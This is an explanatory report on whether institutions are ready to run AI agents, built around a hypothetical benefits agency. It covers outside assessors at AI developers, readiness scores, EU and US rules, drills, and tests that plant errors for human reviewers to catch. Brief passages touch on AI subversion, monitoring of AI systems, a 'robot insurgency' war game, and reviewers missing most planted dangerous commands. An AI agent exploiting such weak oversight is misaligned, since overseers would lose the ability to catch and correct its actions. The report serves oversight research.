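Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, makes the most specific complaints in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She says that the assessors have narrow tasks, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom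 OpenAI had dismissed, calls the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company is now abandoning. He has a grievance, but he was also the technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It says assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list and already have access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. CNA notes that companies also fear assessors could carry secrets to rivals. In the July pilot, OpenAI had visitors accompanied on site and kept their devices on the premises.

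How much these limits matter depends on the assessor's task. An assessor who has to decide whether training rewarded subversion needs the training data and the rewards, but may not need access to Slack. An assessor looking for questions OpenAI forgot to ask needs to hear from people who had no part in writing the claims. In the agency's example, an outsider allowed only to check the three rows would confirm them and miss the wrong addresses. A junior clerk who handles returned post could quickly tell her about those, if the agency let them talk. On present terms, Apollo is much better equipped to check stated claims than to find unstated ones, and METR's freedom to choose where to search within its run makes up for only part of this.

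thezvi takes a similar position. He welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He hopes it will serve as a bridge to fuller access. Anthropic's promise needs the same scrutiny. METR's reviews of its risk reports are independent, but a person who reviews a finished document starts from the questions its authors chose. METR also tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March, before the pledge, which comes closer to what an embedded assessor would do. Whether Anthropic keeps its word depends on whom assessors may question, what they may read, and what they may publish without permission.

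Money and access complicate assessors' independence at every company. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it receives access to models and free use of them. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the assessor back. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. The scientific doubts may be harder to resolve, because even a fully independent assessor has no established way to show that a model is aligned.

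### Which checks the law requires

OpenAI says its assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, so a company that stops complying risks embarrassment rather than a penalty. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body to set safety standards by early 2027. If that body decided what embedded assessors may see and publish, OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of standards.

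American state laws have so far focused on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. Such laws give outsiders something to check and make it risky for a company to describe safeguards it doesn't have.

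Legislators in Illinois (SB 315) and California have also considered checks on developers. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and would give developers with a certificate some protection in court. That protection would create strong demand for certificates, including those from the most lenient certifier. California's AB 1405, from the same year, would in its original form require auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence. This is relevant to the doubts about firms that both work for a developer and assess it.

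The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority more power to evaluate models itself. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to it, including its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. Assessors appointed this way do not need the developer's consent, but the Commission still has to find people with the right expertise.

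### What the agency still has to find out

These laws and pledges apply to developers and focus on the gravest dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company meets the Californian Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers the "catastrophic" risks in the Californian Act and the "systemic" risks in the European law. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If each of the agency's 730,000 changes in a year wrongly cost a claimant £500, the total of £365 million would still fall below the $1 billion threshold.

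An assessor could therefore confirm all four of Apollo's claims for the model the agency rents, and the agency would still not know how the agent reads a letter from a cleaner with two paydays in a month. The developer's assessors have not seen the agency's rulebook, permissions or clerks. Their findings might support the assumption, in the first row of the agency's table, that the agent treats real letters as it treated the test letters. Even then, the agency would have to ask which version they examined, whether they checked the fixes afterwards, and what OpenAI removed from the published report.

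For the other rows, the agency needs its own challenger, such as a public auditor or a welfare advice organisation with technical help. Following the lessons from OpenAI's programme, the agency should let the challenger choose which staff to interview, read complaints and returned post, and publish unfavourable findings. It should also bring the challenger in before it announces a launch date. The agency's legal duties as a deployer may require some of this anyway.

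## What it means for an institution to be ready

An outside challenger can interview the benefits agency's clerks and read its returned post, but she also needs a standard to judge the agency by. Whether the agency has what it needs to run an AI agent and stop it depends on which agent it is and how much work it will do. An institution is therefore ready only for a particular agent and a particular scope of use, meaning the tasks, permissions, number of cases and length of time.

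The agency's plan for its reviewer shows why all three matter. She is supposed to check 100 changes a day, every day of the year. At five minutes each, that takes eight hours and 20 minutes a day, or about 3,000 hours a year, but a full-time clerk works only about 1,700. So the agency is not ready to run the agent at 2,000 changes a day. It could manage 1,000 each weekday, which would give her 50 to check in just over four hours. A neighbouring agency with two reviewers could run the same agent at full volume. This agency could also handle the full volume if someone covered the reviewer's days off and it chose an agent that highlighted the sentence behind each change, which would cut her checking time to two minutes per change.

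To be able to stop the agent, the agency needs staff who can take over its work as well as a way to turn it off. Letters keep arriving after the agent is off, and at five minutes a letter, 2,000 changes a day would occupy about 24 clerks working seven-hour days. If the agency has moved those clerks to other jobs, a backlog of 10,000 changes will build up in five days, and managers will be tempted to turn the agent back on before anyone has found the fault.

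### What other assessments leave out

A benefits agency is not ready to let an AI agent stop payments if its payment system can restart a stopped payment only in the next monthly run. If the agent wrongly stops a payment, the claimant may wait four weeks for her money, even if a reviewer notices the error the same afternoon. The agency would have this problem even if the agent had already worked for two years at a benefits office in another region, and even if the agency had a modern data platform, a published AI policy, a team of data scientists and its lawyers' confirmation that the deployment meets every legal duty. It may still be ready to let the agent correct addresses.

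The agent's two years of service are evidence of technical maturity. Engineers often rate maturity with technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in operation). An assessor could reasonably put this agent at 9. Browne and Bailey object that the scale was designed mainly for hardware. A model can reach level 7, a prototype working in a realistic setting, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The levels also don't measure the quality of the data or whether users know when to trust the system.

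Browne and Bailey propose judging military AI on governance, data readiness and human readiness, as well as on alignment and justified confidence. For governance, an assessor would check whether the purchase contract lets the military inspect and update the model. For human readiness, she would check whether operators know the system's limits, since people can trust a machine too much or ignore it when it is right. A system is meant to meet every criterion before it is deployed, but Browne and Bailey accept that commanders with an urgent need may deploy one that only partly meets a criterion, as long as they know about the shortfall and try to reduce the risk.

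The agency's data platform, policy and data scientists would earn it a good rating on an AI maturity model, which measures an organisation's general ability to adopt AI. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, accept that such models help with budgets and long-term plans, but point out that a ministry or hospital can be "AI ready" in this broad sense and still lack the trained operators or legal groundwork that a particular system needs. A general rating would not prompt anyone to ask about the date of the monthly payment run.

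An institution is not ready to use an agent without a legal basis for doing so, but legal compliance is only part of readiness. The law usually sets a minimum, and in this example no rule sets a deadline for restarting a payment. Evidence of compliance can also be thin. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that when organisations have to document human oversight, they often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can name the reviewer without showing that she has eight hours of checking to do each day on top of her other duties.

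### Institutional Alignment Readiness

Legara and colleagues propose Institutional Alignment Readiness, a way to assess an institution before it deploys a particular AI system. "Alignment" here means the fit between the system and the institution, not whether an agent acts as people intend. A school with too few staff to use the system would do badly on this assessment even if the system behaved well, and a school whose system behaved badly might also do badly.

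The assessment has five dimensions. The table applies them to the benefits agency, with invented findings.

| Dimension | What assessors look for | What they find at the agency | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Someone with authority to approve, limit or refuse the deployment, and a system that fits staff's daily work | Stopped payments restart only once a month | Blocks the agent from stopping payments |
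| Data ecosystem maturity | Data that represents the people affected, and a way to keep it current | Income figures for self-employed claimants arrive a year late | Limits the agent to other claimants |
| Human oversight capacity | Qualified reviewers with the power to overrule the system and somewhere to send hard cases | One reviewer has work for two | Limits the agent to 1,000 changes each weekday |
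| Fiscal sustainability | Money for staff, maintenance and retraining after the pilot | A grant pays the reviewer only until March | Limits the deployment to a pilot ending in March |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | A legal basis for using the data, and a way for people to challenge decisions | A court case may change what the agency must tell claimants | Requires someone to follow the case |

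The last column uses Legara and colleagues' distinction between gaps that block a deployment, gaps that limit its scope and gaps that staff only need to monitor. Assessors then choose one of four verdicts: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment. Here they might approve a pilot that runs until March, in which the agent changes address and income records but clerks still make every decision to stop a payment. The same institution gets a different verdict for each scope, as the definition of readiness implies.

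The dimensions also depend on one another, so the order in which an institution fixes its weaknesses matters. An institution may need a legal basis for sharing data before it can collect a representative sample, and rules on who may see the results can determine who can review them. If the agency hired a second reviewer before its lawyers had settled whether reviewers may see tax records, she might be unable to start work.

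Legara and colleagues recommend that technical staff, compliance experts, frontline workers and an outside reviewer carry out the assessment together before anyone authorises a pilot, and repeat it at each later stage. *When the AI Is Ready, But the Institution Is Not*, a post by one of the three, explains why the first assessment should come before the pilot. Once an organisation has spent money and leaders have attached their names to the project, it starts to treat continuing as the default, even though pilots sound small and safe. A pilot should answer specific questions, such as how long a review really takes, and should not be used to put off decisions about who is in charge.

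### The two school projects behind it

The framework grew out of two projects in a large national school system. Legara and two colleagues anonymised the projects, but all three work at the AI research centre of the Philippine Department of Education.

One project estimates young children's body measurements from ordinary photographs so that schools can refer children who may need help. A first school visit gave the team enough data to build an early model within two months. Collecting data at other schools took more than six further months because the team had to negotiate approval and access at each one and could visit only when the school calendar allowed. About a dozen schools have used the system. The team chose not to roll it out faster because the training photographs covered too narrow a range of schools. It also needed people to whom schools could refer children, and legal arrangements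 for sharing health-related data.

The other project looks for early signs of learning difficulties in recordings of children reading aloud. It replaced an earlier idea that the team abandoned because the necessary data did not exist. Before the system could go beyond a limited pilot, internal reviewers required the team to restrict who could see a child's risk score, compare the results with existing screening, avoid labels that could stigmatise children, and set up a referral route. They also wanted consent procedures, limits on how long schools kept the data, and a plan to continue the work if the leadership changed.

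These accounts make it plausible that a working model can wait months for reasons that an accuracy score would not reveal, such as a school having no one to examine a child whom the system flags. The narrow range of photographs is a weaker example. It arose partly because the institution was slow to open its schools, but it was also a flaw in the model that an ordinary review of the training data could have found.

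Legara and colleagues acknowledge that two cases cannot validate their framework. They derived the five dimensions by asking what had held these two projects back, so the projects were bound to fit. They also claim that each dimension is independently necessary, but neither account describes a project running out of money, so there is little evidence that fiscal sustainability is necessary. Both projects paused before broad deployment, so the cases do not show what happens when an unready institution goes ahead. A proper test would have independent teams assess many deployments in advance and see whether the ones they judged ready went better. Legara and colleagues call for replication in other sectors and countries before anyone recommends the framework for general use.

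Both systems produced an estimate or a risk score for a person to act on, so neither was an AI agent. If a school ignored the output, nothing happened, but the agency's agent changes records unless someone intervenes. The framework covers audit trails and the authority to override a system, but an agency using it for an agent would need to add questions. How many changes can the agent make before somebody notices a fault? Can staff restore the old records? Who can withdraw a permission at night? Who does the work while the agent is off?

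The agency would also need to assess the system's developer. Legara and colleagues suggest a companion assessment of "provider readiness", covering whether the developer can maintain the system, support audits and respond to incidents. Even an agency with excellent staff may struggle to fix problems if the developer takes three weeks to answer a fault report.

### The ProofAgent Index

Bousetouane puts readiness into a number. His ProofAgent Index combines four scores, each from 0 to 100:

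- Evaluation (E) measures how the agent behaves in tests, many of them designed to trick it.
- Context (Q) measures the quality of its instructions, background information, tool descriptions and safeguards.
- Compliance (C) measures the evidence that the agent meets the rules that apply to it.
- Governance (G) measures whether the organisation has assigned an owner, approved a scope, and arranged monitoring, incident response and a way to undo changes.

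With equal weights, the index is the geometric mean of the four:

index = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

A single low score lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. Suppose the agency scores 90 for evaluation, 85 for context and 80 for compliance, but only 20 for governance. The ordinary average is 69 and the geometric mean is 59. In Bousetouane's experiments, a configuration needs 65 to be "ready with caveats" and 85 to be "ready". The agency would therefore be "ready with caveats" by the ordinary average but "not ready" by the geometric mean.

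The protection is limited. If the agency raised its governance score from 20 to 30, which is still very low, its index would rise to 65.5 and it would qualify as "ready with caveats". Bousetouane acknowledges that strong scores can still partly make up for a weak one, so he adds hard blocks, defects that prevent release regardless of the average. They include a prohibited use, a critical safety failure, missing evidence of mandatory compliance and an unresolved governance problem.

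When a hard block applies, the software caps the index at 64, just below the threshold for release, and labels the agent "blocked". The agency's index of 59 is already under the cap, so only the label would change, from "not ready" to "blocked". With a governance score of 80, however, the index would be 84, and a hard block would cut it to 64. Reports also give the uncapped index, so a team can see whether a blocked agent is improving between versions.

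### How Bousetouane tested the index

Bousetouane compared agents in healthcare and finance, using three language models of increasing capability. He ran each model in two versions, one with weak instructions and safeguards and one with much fuller ones, which made 12 configurations across the two fields. He calculated the index for each configuration from 25 turns of testing, then gave each a ten-turn exam with different traps. Four of the 12 passed.

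He measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen passing configuration has a higher index than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. The passing configuration had the higher index in 31 of the 32 possible pairs and tied in the other, so the AUC is 31.5/32, or 0.98.

In a larger trial, the agents made mistakes in 42% of 10,000 turns. Fuller instructions and safeguards cut the rate from 66% to 18%. With this fuller support, the middle model made mistakes in 0.5% of turns, compared with 49% for the strongest model with weak support. The weakest model still made mistakes in 52% of turns with fuller support. Because the trial used traps, these rates do not predict how often an agent would make mistakes in ordinary work.

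The evidence that the index measures institutional readiness is weak. Software from Bousetouane's company calculates the index, sets the traps and judges the answers, so it also defines what counts as failure. Using different traps for the exam keeps the index from just repeating earlier results, but it does not provide an outside measure, such as incidents or complaints once the agent is in service.

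Bousetouane's published scores also cast doubt on what the index adds. All four passing configurations have an evaluation score of at least 96, and the failing ones have about 52 or less. The evaluation score alone would therefore separate them perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but he reports 0.80 for it and cites the full index's higher AUC as evidence that behaviour is not enough. He also credits the cap with raising the AUC from 0.97 to 0.98, but every configuration with a hard block already scored below 57, so the cap changed nothing.

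Even with consistent figures, the exam could not have shown whether governance matters, because an agent answers ten trick questions the same way whether or not a duty manager is on call. To test a governance score, Bousetouane would have to look at what happens after something goes wrong, such as how long an organisation takes to stop its agent and how many people the mistake reaches. The governance evidence comes largely from a file in which the deployer describes the agent's intended use, its autonomy and whether a human oversees it. The agency could truthfully record that a human oversees its agent even if that person has time to oversee only half of its work.

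### Scores or staged verdicts

A score is useful when an organisation has to repeat a check many times. The agency could have software recalculate the index whenever the developer updates the model, and staff would know where to look if one of the four scores suddenly fell. A score also makes it harder for a manager to call the same weakness serious in one project and minor in another.

But the number depends on choices nobody has justified. Equal weights imply that a given percentage improvement in the instructions is worth as much as the same improvement in governance. The thresholds of 65 and 85 are default settings, with no known link to how often agents cause harm. A single number also leaves out scope. The agency could not tell from an index of 59 whether it could safely let the agent correct addresses while clerks keep control of payments.

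*When the AI Is Ready, But the Institution Is Not* states, "I do not think AI governance needs more scoring systems." Staged verdicts suit the agency's decision better than scores because they specify what the agent may do next and what has to change first. But Legara and colleagues set no thresholds for these verdicts, so two teams could assess the same overworked reviewer and disagree about whether her workload should block the deployment or only limit it. A manager who has promised savings also has an incentive to call a blocking gap a limiting one. No one has measured how often assessors agree.

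The two approaches agree that some defects should stop a deployment however good everything else is. The agency can write down these hard blocks before the assessment begins, with figures where possible. For example, it could bar the agent from stopping payments unless staff can restart one within two working days, and from running at all unless someone on duty can suspend it within 15 minutes. Assessors can then use judgement for everything else and give a staged verdict. An index could still help to compare versions of the agent, but the agency should not use it to decide whether to deploy the agent. Drills can later show whether the agency meets its time limits.

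### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act would not normally apply to the benefits agency, which pays in pounds, but it would apply to a similar agency in Ireland. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide whether people receive or keep essential benefits. An agent that only corrected addresses might fall outside this class, because the Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks. What an agency uses an AI agent for therefore affects its legal duties as well as its readiness.

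The Act is in force, but its rules for these systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

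Article 14 mainly concerns design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (here, roughly the developer) must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule or reverse its decisions, and stop it in a safe state. The provider may leave some of these measures to the deployer. An agency that commissions an agent and puts it into service under its own name can also count as the provider, and would then have a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

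The system must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for it between providers and deployers. This matters because a provider can put a warning on the screen, but only the agency deploying the system decides how many cases a reviewer must finish in an hour.

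The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of a deployer of a high-risk AI system, as the EU originally adopted them. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative, and must usually keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. It must tell staff about the system before using it in their workplace, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that should be registered in the EU's database but is not.

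A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. An agency that had reassigned its two dozen clerks would then be legally required to turn off the agent and would have no other way to process claims.

Public bodies also have to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the original text requires them to describe:

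- how, how long and how often they will use the system;
- which groups it is likely to affect, and how it might harm them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the body will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The body must send the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and update the assessment when the facts change. But Article 27 does not set a standard that the results must meet. The agency could report accurately that a wrongly stopped payment takes up to four weeks to restart, and the article itself would not prevent it from deploying the agent. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article is only a minimum and that national authorities may demand a more rigorous examination. On that reading, a member state could require a remedy for the four-week wait before the agent starts.

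These three articles cover human oversight and legal rights in some detail but hardly cover funding. An agency could comply on launch day with a reviewer whose grant runs out in March. It would breach the duty to assign competent oversight only after she left and nobody replaced her, and by then the agent would already be handling claims.

### American and Singaporean guidance

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It applies to federal agencies, so a state benefits office would have to look to state law and the terms of its federal funding for its requirements. The memorandum treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agent that stops income support would fit this description.

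For high-impact AI, the memorandum required agencies to test the system before use, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices and had to stop using systems that did not comply, unless a senior official granted a waiver. The impact assessment includes a cost analysis and an independent review inside the agency, so it comes closer to addressing fiscal sustainability than the EU's Article 27 does.

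M-25-21 also allowed exemptions for pilots of limited size and duration, as long as the agency's chief AI officer certified and tracked them. That makes experiments easier, but it postpones some checks until after projects have gathered momentum. Because the memorandum is an executive instruction rather than a statute, a later administration or budget office can withdraw it, just as M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from the year before. An agency should confirm its current status before relying on it.

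Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. The guidance is voluntary, and the authority intends to revise it as practice develops. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's risks from the start, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information and training they need.

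Much of the advice concerns permissions. An organisation should choose suitable tasks for an agent, restrict the tools and data it can reach, and decide which actions need a person's approval. For example, a clerk could approve each request the agent makes to stop a payment. The framework also warns that people may approve an agent's requests out of habit, so the clerk would need enough time to consider each one.

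## How an institution can test its own readiness

In a readiness test, an institution performs a task while somebody measures how well it goes, whereas a readiness questionnaire collects what people report about the institution. The benefits agency could answer every question in Legara and colleagues' readiness assessment and still not know what would happen if its agent went wrong. It might have a written procedure for stopping the agent and a named manager to carry it out, but not know whether that manager would answer the phone at nine on a Friday evening.

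Huo and colleagues' checklist for organisations that want to deploy agents includes the question "Have you established human oversight and rollback procedures?" An agency can truthfully answer yes as soon as it has written the procedures down. The checklist also includes a trial of the whole workflow in a copy of the live system, but this mainly tests the agent and its software, not the people around them. Checklists are still useful because they take little effort and can reveal gaps, such as a missing procedure for undoing changes, without a drill.

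FedScoop's opinion piece *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* argues that a completed assessment cannot establish whether defences and response procedures will work together. In its example, a security team notices that an attacker is using a stolen password, but the analyst on duty does not know who can approve disabling the account. The European Union's data protection supervisor makes a related point about automated decisions, warning that deployers and the people affected may wrongly assume that a system will perform reliably because a person oversees it (EDPS, 2025).

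Testing only the agent can also miss problems that appear after deployment. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey that the news site VentureBeat ran in August among 140 of its readers and panel members. Of those whose organisations test before deployment, 61% said that an AI agent or feature had passed internal tests in the previous year and then failed in front of customers. The respondents volunteered, so they may not be representative, and the figure is not a failure rate because a company that releases 200 features would answer yes even if only one of them failed this way.

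### Tabletop exercises

The cheapest test is a tabletop exercise, which takes a meeting room and two hours. A facilitator describes an emergency to the people who would handle it, and they explain what they would do. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* collects advice from people who run these exercises for companies. They recommend deciding beforehand what the exercise should find out and how to judge the result, for instance by response time or by whether staff alert the right people. They also add obstacles during the exercise, such as the chief information officer being stuck in a lift.

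The agency might invite the duty manager, the reviewer, the administrator of the records system, a lawyer and someone from the developer. The facilitator tells them that it is 6.40 on a Friday evening, the tax office has sent a file full of wrong incomes, and the agent is now processing it. The facilitator asks who would notice and who may suspend the agent. After 20 minutes, the facilitator adds that the duty manager is on a flight. An observer records how long each decision takes and each time someone says "I assume".

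The agency could count the exercise as failed if the group cannot name, within five minutes, someone on duty that evening with the authority to suspend the agent. It should also count the exercise as failed if the plan depends on something that does not exist, such as a list of home phone numbers that each person assumed someone else kept.

A tabletop exercise only tests what people know and how they decide. The manager can say "I'd switch it off" without anyone finding out whether the switch works. Exercises are also easy to run badly. Brian Donohue, a security researcher whom Hurley interviewed, says that people who start without a clear aim end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". Most of Hurley's interviewees have a commercial interest in the subject because they sell exercises or security services, but this warning is unlikely to help them sell more.

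The exercise is of little use unless someone fixes the problems it exposes. FedScoop recommends making someone responsible for a specific correction to each delay or missing piece of information, then checking that the correction worked. For example, after its first exercise on an AI security incident, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set out to write the lessons into a playbook, and SecurityWeek reports that it planned a second exercise to test the playbook.

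### Government exercises for AI emergencies

Governments have started to rehearse for much larger emergencies than a weekend of wrongly stopped payments. By Girven's count, the American research organisation RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by October 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. The scenarios concern artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, and each run lasts two hours. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one scenario after four runs. Players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and they have to recommend a response to a "robot insurgency".

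A later report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China exploited American anger about AI and lost jobs, then attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to act, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart. RAND also found serious gaps between levels of government. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or much understanding of the systems involved. The agency could have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a local office will hear from angry claimants before headquarters sees anything odd in the daily totals.

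*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members in a simulated crisis.

A tabletop exercise may not test readiness. In April 2026 the US Army held one with 14 security executives from technology companies. The aim was to speed up the adoption of agents for cyber defence, according to *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, which the Army's public affairs office wrote and EIN Presswire published.

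RAND's findings come from invented crises, and the design of a crisis affects what players find difficult. If the scenario makes protest and foreign influence hard to tell apart, players will be slow to identify the culprit. The games also don't show that a government that has rehearsed will do less harm, or suffer less, in a real emergency. Testing this would require comparing institutions that drill with similar ones that don't, and even then the ones that drill may simply be better run. An agency with 20 local offices could get better evidence by choosing ten at random to drill in the spring and giving all 20 a surprise test in the summer. Without such evidence, the more modest argument for drills is that they expose faults, such as a missing phone list, that staff can then correct.

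### Running the agent beside the clerks

In parallel running, clerks process the letters as they always have, while the agent works on copies of them and nothing it does takes effect. The agency might do this for 30 days. Unlike a replay of last year's letters, parallel running includes whatever arrives that morning, such as a new form or a late file from the tax office, and it shows whether the data connections can handle a full day's work.

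Each day, software compares the agent's 2,000 changes with the clerks' and flags any differences. Another clerk then decides which answer is right, without knowing which is the agent's. If the agent and the clerks disagree on 3% of changes, she will have 60 to settle a day, which takes six hours at six minutes each. She should also check some cases where they agree, since both may have made the same mistake. If she finds no errors in 200 of these, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the agreed answers are wrong. That is much weaker assurance than the agency wants, but the check takes only 20 hours.

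If software resets the agent's copy of the records to match the real records every night, mistakes don't carry over to the next day. But in live use, a wrong address entered on Monday would still be there when a letter arrived on Wednesday, and might cause a second mistake. Keeping a second copy that nobody resets would let the agency see how mistakes build up. With both copies, the agent's tools should return the same messages as in live use.

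Parallel running also tests the plan for supervision. The agency can time its reviewer as she checks 100 randomly chosen changes by the agent each day. Suppose each check takes six minutes instead of the planned five, because she often has to open the original letter. The 100 reviews then need ten staff hours a day, or 3,650 hours a year. At about 1,700 working hours per clerk, two full-time reviewers would no longer be enough. She could still handle the smaller pilot, where reviewing 50 of the 1,000 changes made each weekday would take her five hours.

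The agency could treat the trial as failed if reviewing takes more hours than its staff have, or if the agent passes more than, say, a tenth of the letters back to clerks. It should certainly treat the trial as failed if the agent would have wrongly stopped even one payment, because an agent exactly at the agency's limit would make that error in only about one 30-day trial in 13. A clean trial is much weaker evidence. Making 60,000 changes without a grave error is evidence only that the agent makes fewer than one such error in 20,000 changes, or about 37 a year.

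Parallel running doesn't test how claimants will react or whether staff can stop the agent, because the agent's decisions don't take effect. It also saves no money, since the agency pays for both the agent and all its clerks. A manager who has promised savings will want to end it early.

### Planting errors among the reviewer's cases

When a reviewer approves nearly everything, the agency cannot tell from her approvals alone whether she is careless or the agent is nearly always right. If she reviews about 100 changes a day and the agent makes a grave error once in 10,000 changes, she will see one about every 100 days, so even a perfect reviewer would find none on most days.

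The agency can test whether its reviewer catches the agent's errors by planting some. Someone outside the review team takes letters to which the right answer is known, pairs each with a wrong change, and adds them to the reviewer's queue. Some errors should be obvious, some subtle, and some should be mistakes the agent made during parallel running. The reviewer knows that some cases will be planted, but not which ones. Software removes each planted case after she has dealt with it, so no claimant's record changes. At two a day, 60 planted errors take 30 days and about six hours of her time.

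Suppose the reviewers catch 51 of the 60, which is 85%. With so few cases, the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.85, n is the number of planted errors, 60, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 74% to 92%. Planting 240 errors and catching 204 would give the same rate with a narrower interval, about 80% to 89%.

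Whether 85% is good enough depends on what the agency wants from the check. The reviewer sees only 5% of changes, so she mainly helps the agency estimate how often the agent goes wrong, and the agency can adjust that estimate for the errors she misses. If she finds 17 errors of any kind in a month, there were probably about 20 in her sample and 400 among all the changes. Using the ends of the interval instead of 85% gives a range of about 370 to 460, and the true range is wider because a count as small as 17 is itself imprecise.

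An 85% catch rate would be far too low for the clerk who approves requests to stop payments. The plan assumed that she would miss at most one wrongful request in 100. If she missed 15 in 100, the agent could send only six or seven wrongful requests a year before the agency exceeded its limit of one grave error. Showing that the agent is that reliable would take about 328,000 clean trials instead of 22,000, or 164 days of its work instead of 11.

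The agency should therefore set a pass mark for each role before it plants any errors. If it wants 95% confidence that reviewers catch more than 80% of errors, they have to catch at least 54 of the 60. Catching 51 would be a fail, even though that is 85% of the planted errors.

The test should also check whether the reviewer rejects correct changes, because a reviewer who rejected every change would catch all 60. Someone should look at a sample of the changes she rejected and count how many were correct. If she rejects 5% of correct changes, a colleague will have about five a day to sort out, and five claimants' records will be out of date in the meantime.

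### What experiments show about human reviewers

Policies often require a person to oversee government algorithms. These policies assume that people can do this well, but experiments give little support for that assumption.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large planted-error test. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, normally asked the user's permission before running a command. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers caught the planted command 143 times (13.6%). The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more requests.

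Anthropic carried out this study to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no projects of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a clerk whose approval could leave someone unable to pay the rent. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how the agency's reviewers would perform. The fall over a session is more worrying, because a reviewer with 100 cases a day will pass her fiftieth soon after lunch. The agency should spread its planted errors over the day and compare how many its reviewers catch in the morning and in the afternoon. A drop from 28 of 30 to 23 of 30 could still easily be chance.

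Anthropic also found that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of the permission requests they see but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that the agency's clerks might pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a hundred small ones. It does not prove that people read plans more carefully, because most single commands are probably harmless and people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different one. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about a type of command. An agency should check whether its own staff also avoid reviewing requests individually, for instance by selecting a whole page of them and approving them together.

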